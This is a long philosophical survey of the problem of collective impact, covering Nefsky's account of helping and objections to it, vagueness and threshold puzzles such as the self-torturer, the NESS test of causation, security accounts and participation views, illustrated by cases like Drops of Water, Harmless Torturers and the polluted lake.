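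She also distinguishes *objective* reasons, which depend on the facts, from *subjective* reasons, which depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart however little the altruists pour. Then no altruist has an objective reason to pour, at least not one based on helping. But if an altruist has never heard of the machine, her pint could help as far as she knows, and this gives her a subjective reason. Mere ignorance shouldn't be enough, however, or people could acquire reasons just by refusing to find out the facts. The altruist presumably needs some evidence that the men's relief depends on what she and the others pour.

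Even a fairly strong reason to do something does not by itself make it an obligation. Nefsky argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that the obligation in these cases is usually *imperfect*, a term she takes from Kant. You have to refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but not on every occasion when you could. So she agrees with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that it need not be wrong to take a gas-guzzling car out on one sunny Sunday afternoon. But she denies that this frees the driver of any obligation, because we can tell whether he has met it only by looking at his choices over time.

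### When machines supply the rest of the water

Fanciullo tests the account by replacing the other altruists with machines. In One Mechanism, ten thousand men are thirsty and you have a pint of water, but nobody else is there to pour. A mechanism will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. You are as confident that it will release the 9,999 pints as you were, in Drops of Water, that enough altruists would pour.

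It now seems pointless to add your pint. If the mechanism releases its water, the men won't notice yours, and if it doesn't, yours won't relieve anyone. But the men may or may not get relief, and if they don't, it will be for lack of water. So your pint seems to meet Nefsky's condition just as well as it did before.

She could reply that her condition concerns a lack of *acts*. A mechanism doesn't act, so if it fails to release its water, the men don't suffer for lack of acts of pouring. Fanciullo grants that this reply has some force, but his next case, 9,999 Mechanisms, makes it look less attractive. Each mechanism now holds one pint and is as likely to release it as the altruist it replaces was to pour. If only acts count, you have no reason to pour alongside these machines, even though you would have a good reason to pour alongside 9,999 people who were exactly as likely to contribute.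 In Raised Stakes, everyone on Earth except you is in the desert and will die without enough water. There is an extra pint for each extra person, and you and the mechanisms hold equal shares. It would be very strange if you had no reason to pour here just because the other contributors were machines.

In a further case, Slips on Water, the other potential contributors are people again, but none of them intends to contribute. Each stands on a slippery floor, and as he goes to announce that he won't give his water, there is a good chance that he will slip and spill it into the cart. Fanciullo counts these spills as acts, though unintentional ones, so Nefsky's condition gives you a reason to pour. He doubts this about as much as he doubts that you should pour alongside the mechanisms. He concludes that if it matters who the other contributors are, it matters because of their intentions. Nefsky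 could require the other acts to be intentional, but Fanciullo thinks she would then need to explain why intentions matter.

A simpler solution would be for Nefsky to make the condition about a lack of contributions, whether from people, machines or accidents, rather than a lack of acts. You would then have a reason to pour in the cases 9,999 Mechanisms, Raised Stakes and Slips on Water. Fanciullo finds these cases somewhat less compelling than Drops of Water, but he also thinks that the identity of the other contributors seems irrelevant. Nefsky could make this change without giving up much. In her 2023 article, she leaves open exactly what makes a contribution non-superfluous, and insists only that a solution must show that the individual act is of some use.

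This doesn't help with One Mechanism, however, because your pint in that case clearly meets the condition once the word "acts" is removed. Nefsky might say that releasing 9,999 pints at once is a different *kind* of contribution from pouring one, so the men wouldn't be suffering for lack of contributions like yours. But this reply isn't available in Strategic Organizing, a case from Nye and colleagues that has the same structure.

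Suppose you can help unionise either the day shift or the night shift at your workplace. The day shift needs three organisers. Three workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and otherwise none will. The night shift needs four organisers, and you have a 50% chance of persuading three other workers there to join you, and otherwise none will. You should obviously choose the night shift, where you have a 50% chance of being the fourth organiser it needs. Your help would make no difference on the day shift, because there will either be enough organisers without you or too few even with you.

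Yet joining the day shift meets Nefsky's condition. The union may succeed or fail, and if it fails, it will be because it had too few organisers. The other organisers are doing the same kind of thing as you. The factors that affect the strength of the reason don't favour the night shift either. We can suppose that a union would be worth as much to either shift, and each effort has an even chance of success if you join it. Your contribution might even seem larger on the day shift, where you would be one of three organisers needed instead of one of four.

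Nefsky doesn't have to say that the two choices are equally good. She accepts that a chance of making a difference can matter as well as helping, so she can say that you have an extra reason to choose the night shift. But it is still an objection that she would have to say you have a reason of the same general kind to join the day shift, even though you can be certain that you would be no use there. The problem both here and in One Mechanism is that either all the other contributions are made or none are, so nothing that might happen would make yours useful. An outcome can be open and depend on a certain kind of contribution even if it isn't open in any way that involves you.

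### Does the account meet Nefsky's own standards?

Asker, a philosopher whose 2023 argument Nye and colleagues discuss, raises a different sort of problem. Asker takes Nefsky's complaints about rival theories and turns them into standards that her own account should meet:

- *Weightiness*: the reason must be strong enough that a minor pleasure or convenience doesn't easily outweigh it.
- *Generalizability*: the account must find such a reason in all the collective impact cases that concern us.
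- *Connectedness*: the reason must be a reason specifically to do the type of act that could collectively cause or prevent the outcome.

Nefsky argued that a tiny chance of making a difference often gives too weak a reason to act, and that sometimes there is no such chance. The Connectedness standard comes from her objection that a reason to express solidarity is not specifically a reason to pour the water.

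Asker argues that reasons to help can be just as weak. Suppose a shopper is deciding whether to buy a chicken from a factory farm. Enough shoppers could put factory farms out of business by refusing to buy from them, but legislators could also close the farms without shoppers' help. A boycott might fail even if many people joined it, because producers could find new markets or cheaper methods. It is also doubtful that enough people will join soon enough. So by refusing this chicken, the shopper has only a small chance of making a small contribution to an improvement that might come about in some other way, and a reason like that is not hard to outweigh.

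Nefsky could reply that the fact that an act makes progress gives a strong reason to do it, however small the expected contribution. But a defender of the rival view could say the same about any chance of making a difference, however small. Asker sees no grounds for accepting only one of these claims.

The figures for the election support Asker. If 75 million people vote for the winner and we treat their contributions as equal, each vote is a 75-millionth of what elected her. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of helping gives 1 in 150 million, which is smaller than the 1 in 60 million chance of making a difference. There are other ways to combine the two numbers, but anyone who thinks the reason depends on the size of the contribution, as Nefsky seems to, can't just compare the 50% with the 1 in 60 million.

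Nye and colleagues agree with Asker that Nefsky's account and the rival view are in a similar position, but they are more hopeful about it. They think people who rely on the chance of making a difference already have good answers to the charge that their reasons are too weak, and that Nefsky could use similar ones. One is that the stakes may be enormous. She can also say that since the obligation is imperfect, the reason to skip one particular drive doesn't need to be strong. These replies make the objection less serious, but they also make her account less attractive, because in large cases helping was supposed to give us a better reason than a minute chance of making a difference. Asker does accept that Nefsky's account has wider scope, because it can give us a reason even where there is no chance of making a difference.

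To apply the standard of Connectedness, Nefsky has to say what counts as another act of the same type. If the type in Drops of Water is "pouring in a pint", which is the most obvious answer, then pouring any other amount, even nine-tenths of a pint, is a different type of act. If the type is "adding water", it includes adding a single drop, and the reason to give a pint seems to be equally a reason to give a drop and keep the rest. Nefsky had already made this complaint about the view of Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren, who hold that you have a reason to pour because adding anything to the water in the cart makes you a participant in the relief.

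Nefsky has a good reply in a note to her 2023 article. She says that a theory may be adequate even if it gives you some reason to add a single molecule, provided that it gives you a much stronger reason to add a pint. Her account can do this if larger contributions give stronger reasons. Asker grants that this helps a lot, but objects that it still doesn't pick out the type of act that could bring about the relief. This objection seems too demanding. An altruist who knows that a pint is far better than a drop, and a drop better than nothing, doesn't need a boundary between types of act to know what to do.

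The reply works because everyone adds to the same *underlying dimension*, the water in the cart. It works less well when people contribute in different ways. Suppose a government changes a bad policy after some people have marched, others have argued online and one has written an influential report. If the government had kept the policy, would the reason have been too few acts like the report, too few like the marches, or too few of every kind?

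Nye and colleagues suggest a way to compare the sizes of such contributions. For each act, we take the probability of the policy change given that act and divide it by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the acts. If there are a thousand acts and each makes the change equally probable, each contributes a thousandth. This measures size even when there is nothing like water to measure. But to apply Nefsky's condition, we also have to know which acts are of the same type, and we can't learn that from the formula. Nye and colleagues concede in a note that some of Asker's worry may remain. If the type includes only this act, the condition holds only if the outcome may fail for lack of this act, so the act must be able to make a difference. If the type includes every act that adds to the collective effect, we have to know which acts add to it before we can apply the condition, and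 that is close to what we were supposed to learn from the condition. The same difficulty arises for acts that are too small to be of any use, such as putting a quarter into a machine that sells nothing for less than four dollars.

Nye and colleagues would revise the account by measuring how much an act helps by its chance of making a difference or, once the outcome has occurred, by how easily the act could have made one. A voter could still say that she has a 50% chance of helping to elect the better candidate, though only to a very small degree, and nobody would have a reason to organise the day shift. But Nefsky would have to give up what is most distinctive in her view. An act with no chance of making a difference would not help at all, and she believes that pouring a pint in Drops of Water has no such chance.

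## What if the harm has no sharp threshold?

The fish in the polluted lake die if the water contains 10 units of pollutant and survive if it contains 9. The Harmless Torturers' victims seem to have no such threshold. A thousand turns of the switch take a victim from mild to severe pain, but no single turn seems to do so. Nefsky relies on a similar point when she says that a pint has no chance of making a difference in Drops of Water. If no particular pint turns thirst into relief, your pint can't be the one that does.

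This is the structure of the *sorites* paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. For a victim on a dial with a thousand settings, the reasoning goes:

1. At setting 0, he is not in severe pain.
2. If he is not in severe pain at one setting, he is not in severe pain at the next one up.
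3. So he is not in severe pain at setting 1,000.

The conclusion is false and the first step is true, so something must be wrong with the second step. But if the second step is simply false, then at some setting one more turn puts the victim in severe pain, and whoever makes that turn makes a difference.

### The self-torturer

In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines one man taking all the turns. The man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. Once a week he may move up one setting and get $10,000, but he can never go back down.

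Each week, moving up a setting seems worth it to him, because he gets a lot of money and feels no worse. But at setting 1,000 he is rich and in agony, and he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. So he prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000.

The puzzle arises because the person compares the settings two at a time, and the agony he wants to avoid doesn't show up in any of these comparisons. Since he alone makes the choices, the puzzle can't be due to the number of agents or to anyone's selfishness. Quinn advises him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next setting will still look better when he gets there.

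A Harmless Torturer who asks only what his turn adds to everyone else's makes one of these misleading comparisons. But he can't simply take Quinn's advice, because he controls only one turn, not the whole series. We still have to say what he should compare instead.

### Is there a threshold after all?

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argues that the cases are misdescribed. Suppose we ask the victim at each setting whether he feels worse than he did at the start. He says no at the lowest settings and yes at setting 1,000, so there must be a first setting at which he says yes. If his answers reflect how he feels, he must feel something there that he didn't feel one setting earlier, so that turn made a perceptible difference. Nefsky calls this kind of reply "denying the description", because it rejects the claim that no single act makes a difference.

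In a reply published the same year, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, she objects that a change in the victim's answer need not reflect a change in how he feels. Anyone repeatedly asked a yes-or-no question about something that changes gradually will switch answers at some point. If we ran the series again, the victim might well switch at a different setting, even with the same current at each setting. She also points out that Kagan uses sorites reasoning in reverse. The same argument would show that a single grain can make a heap, and people who doubt that have as much reason to doubt that a single turn makes the victim's pain worse.

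Zach Barnett, in *No Free Lunch* (2018), agrees with Kagan that acts can't all be too small to matter if together they matter a great deal. But his arguments don't rely on a series of adjacent settings, so they avoid this kind of objection.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. He turns to theories of vagueness to settle the matter. On the *epistemic* view, a vague expression such as "severe pain" has an exact boundary, but we can't know where it is. There is therefore a first setting at which the victim is in severe pain. On *supervaluationism*, the expression has many candidate meanings, each with an exact boundary, and nobody has chosen between them. A sentence is true if it is true on every candidate meaning. "There is a first setting at which he is in severe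 pain" is therefore true. But "setting 612 is the first" is true on at most some candidate meanings, so it is not true, and the same goes for every other setting in the vague region.

Either theory gives Kagan a threshold, but it may not be the kind he needs. Suppose "severe pain" starts to apply at setting 612. The torturer who turns the dial from 611 to 612 makes it true that the victim is in severe pain, but the victim may be unable to feel any change. It would be strange to think that this torturer did something much worse than the one before him just because a word starts to apply at 612. To show that a single turn matters in the way Kagan supposes, we need a difference in how the victim feels, and an account of the word "severe" doesn't supply one. If pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, as Parfit believes, a single turn could still make the victim's pain worse, but many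 people reject that view.

### Sets without a smallest size

The missing threshold also causes trouble for the NESS test, which requires a set of acts that is enough for the harm with the act in question but not without it. In the lake case, we can find such a set by removing pollutant until removing any more would leave too little for the harm. With the dial, a thousand turns are clearly enough for severe pain, but so are 999. If we keep removing turns, it eventually stops being clear that the remaining ones are enough, but we never find a set that is clearly enough with a certain turn and clearly not enough without it. So whatever set we propose, a torturer can reply either that it would have been enough without his turn or that it isn't clearly enough with it.

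We could try to avoid this by treating the electric current, rather than the pain, as the outcome. Current has exact quantities, so we can say which sets of turns are minimal for a current of at least 900 units. Every turn then helps to cause a current of that size. But people object to the current only because of the pain, so we would still have to show that helping to cause the current means helping to cause the pain.

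The theories of vagueness are more useful here than they were for Kagan. Let *N* be the smallest number of turns that causes severe pain. If *N* has an exact but unknown value, as the epistemic view implies, any *N* turns form a minimal sufficient set. Each torturer belongs to many of these sets, so he passes the test. On supervaluationism, he belongs to such a set whichever value of *N* we choose, so it is true that his turn was a necessary part of a sufficient set, even though we can't name the set.

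Passing the NESS test this way is odd, because a judge who asked which set made a defendant a cause would have to be told that such a set exists but that no particular set is it. Still, the test doesn't require us to know the threshold, and the torturer's reply works only against sets we can name. The difficulty is more serious for someone who rejects both theories and thinks there is no smallest sufficient number. If no set is minimal, it may be indeterminate whether the turn was a cause.

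Hoffmann-Kolss (2024) argues in *Three Kinds of Causal Indeterminacy* that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another. Her examples include sorites paradoxes about causation itself, causation by absences, and causes that operate by chance. She also points out that if people are morally responsible only for what they causally contributed to, and it is indeterminate whether someone contributed, it may be indeterminate whether that person is responsible. It would be uncomfortable to conclude this about each of a thousand people who together tortured someone.

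### Extra help

Perhaps we shouldn't look for a minimal set at all. Yablo, in *Relevance without Minimality*, points out that if a tug-of-war team is larger than it needs to be, we don't conclude that it won without its members' help.

Philosophers had good reason to want minimal sets, because they exclude irrelevant factors. Socrates died after drinking hemlock in a toga. Drinking hemlock in a toga is sufficient for death, but the toga had nothing to do with it. Requiring a condition with no unnecessary parts excludes the toga and keeps the hemlock. But the same requirement can also exclude factors that are relevant.

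One of Yablo's examples resembles the polluted lake. The US Senate needs 51 members present to conduct certain business, and 52 arrive at the same time. The group of 52 isn't minimal, since 51 would be enough, but each senator belongs to some minimal group of 51, so we can still count everyone as contributing. The NESS test handles the bus that twenty people push over a cliff in the same way.

That method fails when there are no minimal groups to belong to. Yablo imagines a buzzer that sounds when a truck weighing more than 70,000 pounds drives onto a scale. No weight is the smallest that sets it off, since there is always a lighter one still above 70,000 pounds. If causes had to come from minimal conditions, the buzzer would go off for no reason. Yablo also imagines that God is pleased if people praise him on infinitely many days. Praise on every day from now on is enough, but so is praise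 on every day from tomorrow on, and so on. It would be absurd to conclude that no day's praise contributes to his pleasure.

Yablo's solution is to ask how *fully* a condition guarantees the outcome. If Alice has three children and Bert has two, it is no truer that Alice is a parent than that Bert is, but more children make it true in her case, especially if both of Bert's children are also hers. Similarly, praise from today on guarantees God's pleasure more fully than praise from tomorrow on. Adding that dogs bark every day does not make the guarantee any fuller. So a smaller sufficient condition shows that part of a larger one is irrelevant only if the smaller one guarantees the outcome just as fully. Yablo calls this *focused* minimality.

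His examples have no minimal condition because something in them is infinite or continuous. The dial has only a thousand settings, and the problem there is vagueness, but the same idea applies. Suppose 900 turns are clearly enough for severe pain. Adding my turn to the other 999 creates more combinations of 900 turns, and each is another way for the pain to come about. A thousand turns therefore guarantee the pain more fully than 999 do, and my turn contributes. We can say this without knowing the smallest number of turns that would have been enough.

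Much depends on what counts as a "way", though. Suppose one torturer hums while he works. Nine hundred turns together with his humming are also sufficient for the pain. If that combination counts as a further way for the pain to come about, the humming contributes too. Yablo would exclude the combination because it includes something extra, just as singing and dancing is not a way of singing. He gives several tests for ways but doesn't try to define them, and he admits that it would be circular to rely on a general idea of relevance. His most useful test compares ways with parts. Yodelling is a way of singing because part of not singing is not yodelling. This test works well for yodelling, but in the dial case it is easier to see that humming is irrelevant than to derive this from the tests.

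Yablo counts extra help as help. Nefsky would disagree in some cases. If a parking meter already has enough coins in it, adding a third makes your safety from a ticket better supported, but seems to her to be of no use. Yablo is trying to identify which factors contributed to an outcome, which doesn't necessarily tell people whether they had a reason to add another.

### Making an outcome more secure

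Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, gives an account of reasons that he developed partly with Caroline Touborg. An act that makes no difference to whether an outcome occurs may still change how *secure* the outcome is, that is, how much would have had to be different for it not to occur. On this account, you have a reason to do something if it makes a good outcome more secure and a bad outcome less secure. An outcome that doesn't occur can also be more or less secure, depending on how far it was from occurring.

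The four people who polluted the lake, A with 6 units, B and C with 4 each and D with 2, show how this works. We can ask how many of them would have had to withdraw their contributions to save the fish:

| Person already absent | Units in the lake | Further withdrawals needed to save the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | Two, such as B and C |
| A | 10 | One: B, C or D |
| B | 12 | One: A or C |
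| C | 12 | One: A or B |
| D | 14 | One: A |

With all four people present, two would have to withdraw to prevent the fish from dying. If any one of the four were absent, only one more would have to withdraw. So each person makes the death of the fish more secure, though none makes a difference to whether the fish die.

Counting withdrawals is a simplification, because the account measures an outcome's security by the distance between possible worlds. If an outcome occurs, it is more secure the further away the most similar world is, at the time of the act, in which it doesn't occur. A single large withdrawal might take us further from the actual world than a single small one, but counting withdrawals would treat the two the same.

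The count can also bring back an oddity of the NESS test. Suppose B and C had added 5 units each. With all four people present, two would have to withdraw to save the fish. Without D, the total would be 16, and two would still have to withdraw, because removing A alone leaves 10. So D's 2 units add no security, just as they failed the NESS test. But this result depends on which alternatives we consider. If people could also have added smaller amounts, D might count again, because the others would have to cut back further with his units in the lake.

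To settle this, Gunnemyr uses a *possibility horizon*, the range of possibilities that are relevant to what someone has reason to do. At a minimum, it includes every combination of choices open to the people involved. As a rule of thumb, we hold everything else fixed. If we also held everyone else's choices fixed, a torturer's turn would make no relevant difference to the victim's pain, and he would have no reason to refrain. People may be torn about these cases because they move between this narrow range of possibilities and the wider one. The argument for the wider range is that if everybody did what he had reason to do, the group should get the best outcome it could. On the narrow range, a thousand torturers could each have no reason to stop, so the group could fall short of that outcome even if everybody did what he had reason to do.

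The account is particularly well suited to harms with no sharp threshold. Suppose *k* people turn the dial and *N* turns are enough for severe pain. If *k* is at least *N*, then *k* − *N* + 1 of them would have to withdraw to prevent it. Without one torturer, the number is *k* − *N*, so his turn raises it by one. Because this is true for every candidate value of *N*, we don't have to know the threshold or even think that there is a single one, just as an aeroplane can get closer to a cloud that has no exact edge.

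The same is true in Drops of Water. Suppose 6,000 others pour in their pints, and it takes 9,000 pints to relieve the men fully. Your pint reduces the number of additional people who would have to pour from 3,000 to 2,999. It also takes the men further from going without any relief. If they get no relief from 1,000 pints or fewer, your pint raises the number of people who would have to withdraw to leave them with none from 5,000 to 5,001. Both comparisons are with outcomes that are clearly better or worse, so we never have to say that the men feel better with 6,001 pints than with 6,000, which is the kind of comparison that misled the self-torturer.

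*Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, applies the account to cases in which there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given total is harmful, or about whether one more contribution plays any causal role. It argues that people still have some moral reason not to make a harm more secure, even if their acts neither determine whether it occurs nor change its probability in any straightforward way. Indeterminacy about whether a total is harmful is fairly easy to deal with, because the extra turn brings the harm closer on every candidate threshold. Indeterminacy about causal role is harder. In Touborg's theory of causation, a cause must both increase the security of its effect and be connected to it by a genuine process. If an account drops the process requirement, a torturer can have a reason to refrain even if we haven't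 established that his turn was a cause. If blame requires causation, we have to restore the process requirement. For the dial, at least, it is easy to meet, since current from every turn reaches the victim.

The security account improves on Nefsky's condition in some of its problem cases. In One Mechanism, the men's relief depends on the single machine whether or not you pour, so your pint makes it no more secure. In another case, you and a woman behind a wall each win a million dollars if you both raise your hands or both keep them down. She raises hers. Keeping yours down *could* have helped you both to win, if she had done the same, but it would actually have lost you the money. The security account gives you no reason to keep your hand down, because it takes what she did as given.

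It does less well in Strategic Organizing, where, without you, the day shift will get either all three of the organisers it needs or none. Since each of the three could choose differently, every combination of their choices is relevant. If all three come forward and you join them, two people would have to withdraw for the union to fail, instead of one. So the account implies that you have a reason to join, even though you know you won't be needed. The account leaves open how strong this reason is, so you could still prefer the night shift, but having a reason to join at all is the same awkward result that Nefsky faced.

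The philosopher Frank Hindriks objects that a principle of this kind about obligations is too flexible, and that it gives the wrong verdict when other people are firmly unwilling to act differently. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2024) reply to both objections and argue that Hindriks's own Threshold Principle goes wrong in cases of pre-emption and low probability. The flexibility objection is hard to dismiss. If 9,999 machines replace the other altruists, your pint makes relief more secure only if the horizon includes the possibility that the machines behave differently, and the rule of thumb doesn't settle whether it does. The rule is clearer for people but seems too generous. Two boat owners may be determined to use a toxic paint that will ruin a lake whatever a third owner does. If the third uses a safe paint, only one of the others, instead of both, would have to change his mind to save the lake.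 That counts as progress only if it matters that one of them could change his mind, even when it is certain that neither will.

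## Do these tests count too many acts as contributions?

The house couldn't have burned down without oxygen, so oxygen passes the NESS test as easily as the arsonist's fire does. A test *overgenerates* if it counts too many things as contributions. It may count something that had nothing to do with the harm, in which case the test is wrong. Or it may count so many genuine causes that we learn very little from knowing that something passes. The test may then be right, but we will need something else to decide whom to blame.

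Critics have four kinds of unwanted contribution in mind:

- background conditions, such as the oxygen
- remote ancestors of the harm, such as the first meeting of the arsonist's parents
- trivial additions, such as a cup of waste tipped into a lake that others have already poisoned
- irrelevant items slipped into a sufficient set, such as the colour of somebody's shirt

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, use a railway accident to show how quickly background conditions multiply. A switchman fails to pull a switch, and two trains collide. His failure guarantees a collision only if nobody else prevents it. If Bill Gates had been carefully watching the switchman, the trains would not have collided, so Gates's failure to watch him, like yours, also passes the test.

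As an example of a remote cause, they imagine someone recklessly throwing a stone that knocks out a bird. The bird falls into a smokestack, catches fire, wakes up, flies out and dies over a fireworks factory, which explodes. The explosion shakes a flowerpot off a windowsill ten blocks away, and it lands on someone's head.

Neither example shows that the NESS test is wrong. The stone led to the injury, and the but-for test also counts both the stone and Gates's failure as causes. Fumerton and Kress think it was foolish to expect a purely factual test to pick out the few causes that matter to a court. The NESS test still excludes indefinitely many acts, and someone whose act caused nothing on any test is not liable.

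### A fifth polluter

Trivial additions are harder, because it is less clear that they are causes at all. In the polluted lake, where 10 units kill the fish, A added 6 units, B and C added 4 each, and D added 2. Suppose that E also added 1 unit. E passes the NESS test only if some combination of the other contributions comes to at least 9 units but less than 10. The other four amounts are all even, so no combination of them falls in that range, and E isn't a cause according to the test.

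But perhaps a set can include only part of what somebody added. Five of A's units, B's four and E's one add up to exactly 10, and without E's unit they add up to 9. All of these units were in the lake. If this set counts, E is a cause.

The test requires a set of actual conditions, but it doesn't specify whether "A added at least 5 units" counts as a condition or only as part of the condition that A added 6. We have to choose, and the verdict on E depends on our choice. The security account requires a similar choice. If we count people, two would have to withdraw to save the fish, with or without E. If we count units, E raises the amount that would have to stay out of the lake from just over 6 to just over 7.

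There is a good argument for allowing contributions to be split. Suppose A had made two trips, adding 5 units in the morning and 1 in the afternoon. These would be separate acts, so we could include only the first, and E would pass without any splitting. It is hard to believe that E's part in killing the fish depends on how many trips A made. Splitting also removes the odd result that D fails the test if B and C add 5 units each, because we can count just 4 units from each of them, and D's 2 then complete the set.

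If we can split contributions as finely as we like, every addition passes these tests. Someone who rinsed a dirty cup in the lake helped to kill the fish, because some set of the other pollutants always falls short of a lethal amount by exactly what was on the cup. That may be true, but then being a cause hardly sets an act apart. Splitting is also less natural when a contribution comes in one piece, as a senator's presence does.

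### Does "sufficient" already mean "causally sufficient"?

Whatever we decide about the cup, nobody wants to count the colour of a shirt as a contribution. Simply adding the colour to a set that is already sufficient doesn't make it count, because the set is still sufficient without it.

Fumerton and Kress describe a subtler way for an irrelevant condition to pass. A man is wearing a blue shirt when a short circuit starts a fire in his basement. Let *N* be the full set of conditions that guaranteed the fire. The statement "either he isn't wearing a blue shirt or *N* holds" is true, because *N* holds. It doesn't guarantee a fire, since it would also be true if he were wearing white and the wiring were fine. But together with the fact that he is wearing a blue shirt, it implies *N*, and therefore the fire. Wearing the shirt is then a necessary part of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress propose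 rejecting any set whose other conditions contain a part that would be sufficient by itself. This rules out the either-or statement, because it contains *N*.

That deals with the shirt, but the word "sufficient" raises another problem. Conditions are *lawfully* sufficient for an outcome if they and the laws of nature together guarantee it. In this sense, the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are sufficient for the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't cause that height.

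The same problem affects one of Wright's own examples. A ship fails to reach port on time because a collapsed bridge has blocked the river. A second bridge has also collapsed further upriver. Wright says that the second collapse was not a cause, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that if a ship is below a blockage and has no other route, it won't get past, even if something else stops it first. So the second collapse belongs to a set of conditions that guarantees the delay.

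Wright responds as he does to the case of the second arsonist's fire, by requiring *causal* sufficiency, so the conditions must complete a causal process. But if he is trying to say what causation is, this comes close to "defining causation as causation". Fumerton and Kress allow that even a circular test may help separate the factual part of a causal judgement from the moral part.

They also show that the test can count too few acts as contributions. Suppose someone plants a bomb in a house, triggered by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years, and it goes off after five minutes. If such decay is truly random, nothing guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb was not part of any sufficient set. The but-for test gives the right answer here. But if a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb, set to go off ten minutes later if the first did not, then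 planting the first bomb fails both tests, although that bomb plainly destroyed the house.

### Would the alternative have done the same?

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, accepts the circularity. He writes causal laws as equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and he doesn't try to explain what makes them causal. He then adds a counterfactual requirement to the NESS test. On his definition, an act is a cause of an outcome if:

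1. a chain of steps leads from the act to the outcome, and each step passes the NESS test
2. the agent had some alternative that would not have led to the same outcome through those same steps, or through just some of them.

His example is a familiar one. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The equations are simple enough to put in words:

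- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Suzy's throw leads to a hit, and the hit shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, but only through Billy's hit, which is not a step in the actual chain. So her throw is a cause and Billy's is not, because his rock never hits the bottle.

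Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock shatters the bottle. Because she doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, so Billy's does, and the bottle shatters. Each step passes the NESS test, so that test counts Suzy's restraint as a cause of the damage. Beckers finds this unacceptable, and his definition avoids it. The actual chain runs through what happens to Suzy's rock and then what happens to Billy's. Throwing, her only alternative, would also have shattered the bottle, through the first of these steps alone, so his definition doesn't count her restraint as a cause.

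This is an improvement, but it doesn't help with trivial additions. If E had added nothing to the lake, that would not have helped to kill the fish, so E meets the requirement about alternatives. Whether E passes the NESS test still depends on how we write the equations. E fails if each person's total is one variable, but passes if A's first 5 units and A's sixth are separate variables.

Beckers's models treat background conditions, such as oxygen, as part of a fixed context, and nothing in the context can be a cause. But whoever builds the model decides what goes in the context.

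### Is everyone who adds something a participant?

Wieland and van Oeveren (2020) argue in *Participation and Superfluity* that you participate in a group that causes an outcome if your act adds to the underlying dimension and the outcome occurs because enough others add to it too. This makes E's case easy. E put pollutant in the lake, so E is a participant, and we don't have to split anything. They also hold that you have a reason to avoid participating in a group that causes harm and a reason to participate in one that benefits people.

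Nefsky calls this view Simple Participation and argues that it implies people have moral reasons they don't have. In her case Vending Machine, three people meet two starving hikers beside a machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One of the three has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten-dollar bill, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills will buy three bars, and adding the quarter won't buy a fourth. But the quarter would add to the money in the machine, so on this view the third person has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky thinks he has no more reason to do this than to ask to hold the bars for a moment before the hikers get them.

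A defender might say that the underlying dimension is food, not money. But to be consistent, he may then have to say that a driver contributes to climate change only if her exhaust changes the temperature, and the view would no longer apply to the cases it was meant for. A critic can also easily change the example so that people give food. If two people each give the hikers a cup of rice and a third gives a hundredth of a grain, the third certainly adds to the food.

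Her other case, Locks, involves a harm. Dr. Evil and his henchman are opening the locks on a canal to drown Austin Powers, who is wading in it and can't swim. You get in to rescue him, and your body raises the water very slightly, by an amount that could not make things worse for him. Because you have added to the water level, Simple Participation counts you as a participant in drowning him, which is supposed to give you a reason to stay out. Wieland and van Oeveren can say that the chance of saving his life outweighs this reason. Nefsky replies that raising the water gives you no reason to stay out.

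These cases are also awkward for anyone who wants to split contributions. If we can count just $3.75 of the five-dollar bill, the quarter completes the price of a granola bar and passes the NESS test. And if we leave out enough of the water from the locks, your body is needed to bring the rest up to a fatal level. A defender of the test can accept these results more easily, though, because she only has to say that the quarter and your body were among the causes, not that this gave anybody a reason.

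Wieland (2021) revised the view in *Participation and Degrees*, before Nefsky published these two cases, in response to an earlier objection of hers. The original view gave you a reason not to join a group that would cause harm if it were large enough, even if you knew it would never be that large. It would therefore give you a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because people would die in the crush if everyone in the city walked down it at once.

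On the revised view, the reason is stronger the more likely the group is to cause harm, and it disappears if there is no risk. Wieland's example is a party during the pandemic. You have a strong reason to stay away if the party is so crowded that the virus will certainly spread and the health care system will collapse. You have a moderate reason if this might happen, and no reason if you will be the only guest. Wieland's explanation is that by knowingly joining a group that will cause harm, you show that you are willing to be one of the people who cause it.

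This separates the question of who participates from whether participating matters. But it doesn't solve the problem in Locks. If Dr. Evil is almost certain to succeed, your reason to stay out of the canal should be almost as strong as it can be. Wieland could reply that you have an excellent justification and so display no indifference. He says this about someone who joins a harmful group to get money that will save ten other people. But he also says that joining remains morally problematic to some degree, which is hard to believe about a rescuer who can't make the drowning any worse. Nefsky concludes that if an act expresses indifference, this can't be just because it adds to the underlying dimension.

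The revision doesn't help with the person who rinsed the cup either, because it makes the strength of the reason depend on the likelihood of harm, not the amount added. Wieland allows that the size of a contribution may matter too, but he doesn't say how to combine size with likelihood. In *Participation and Collective Harm* (2024), Van Oeveren and Wieland have since proposed a new account of who belongs to such a group.

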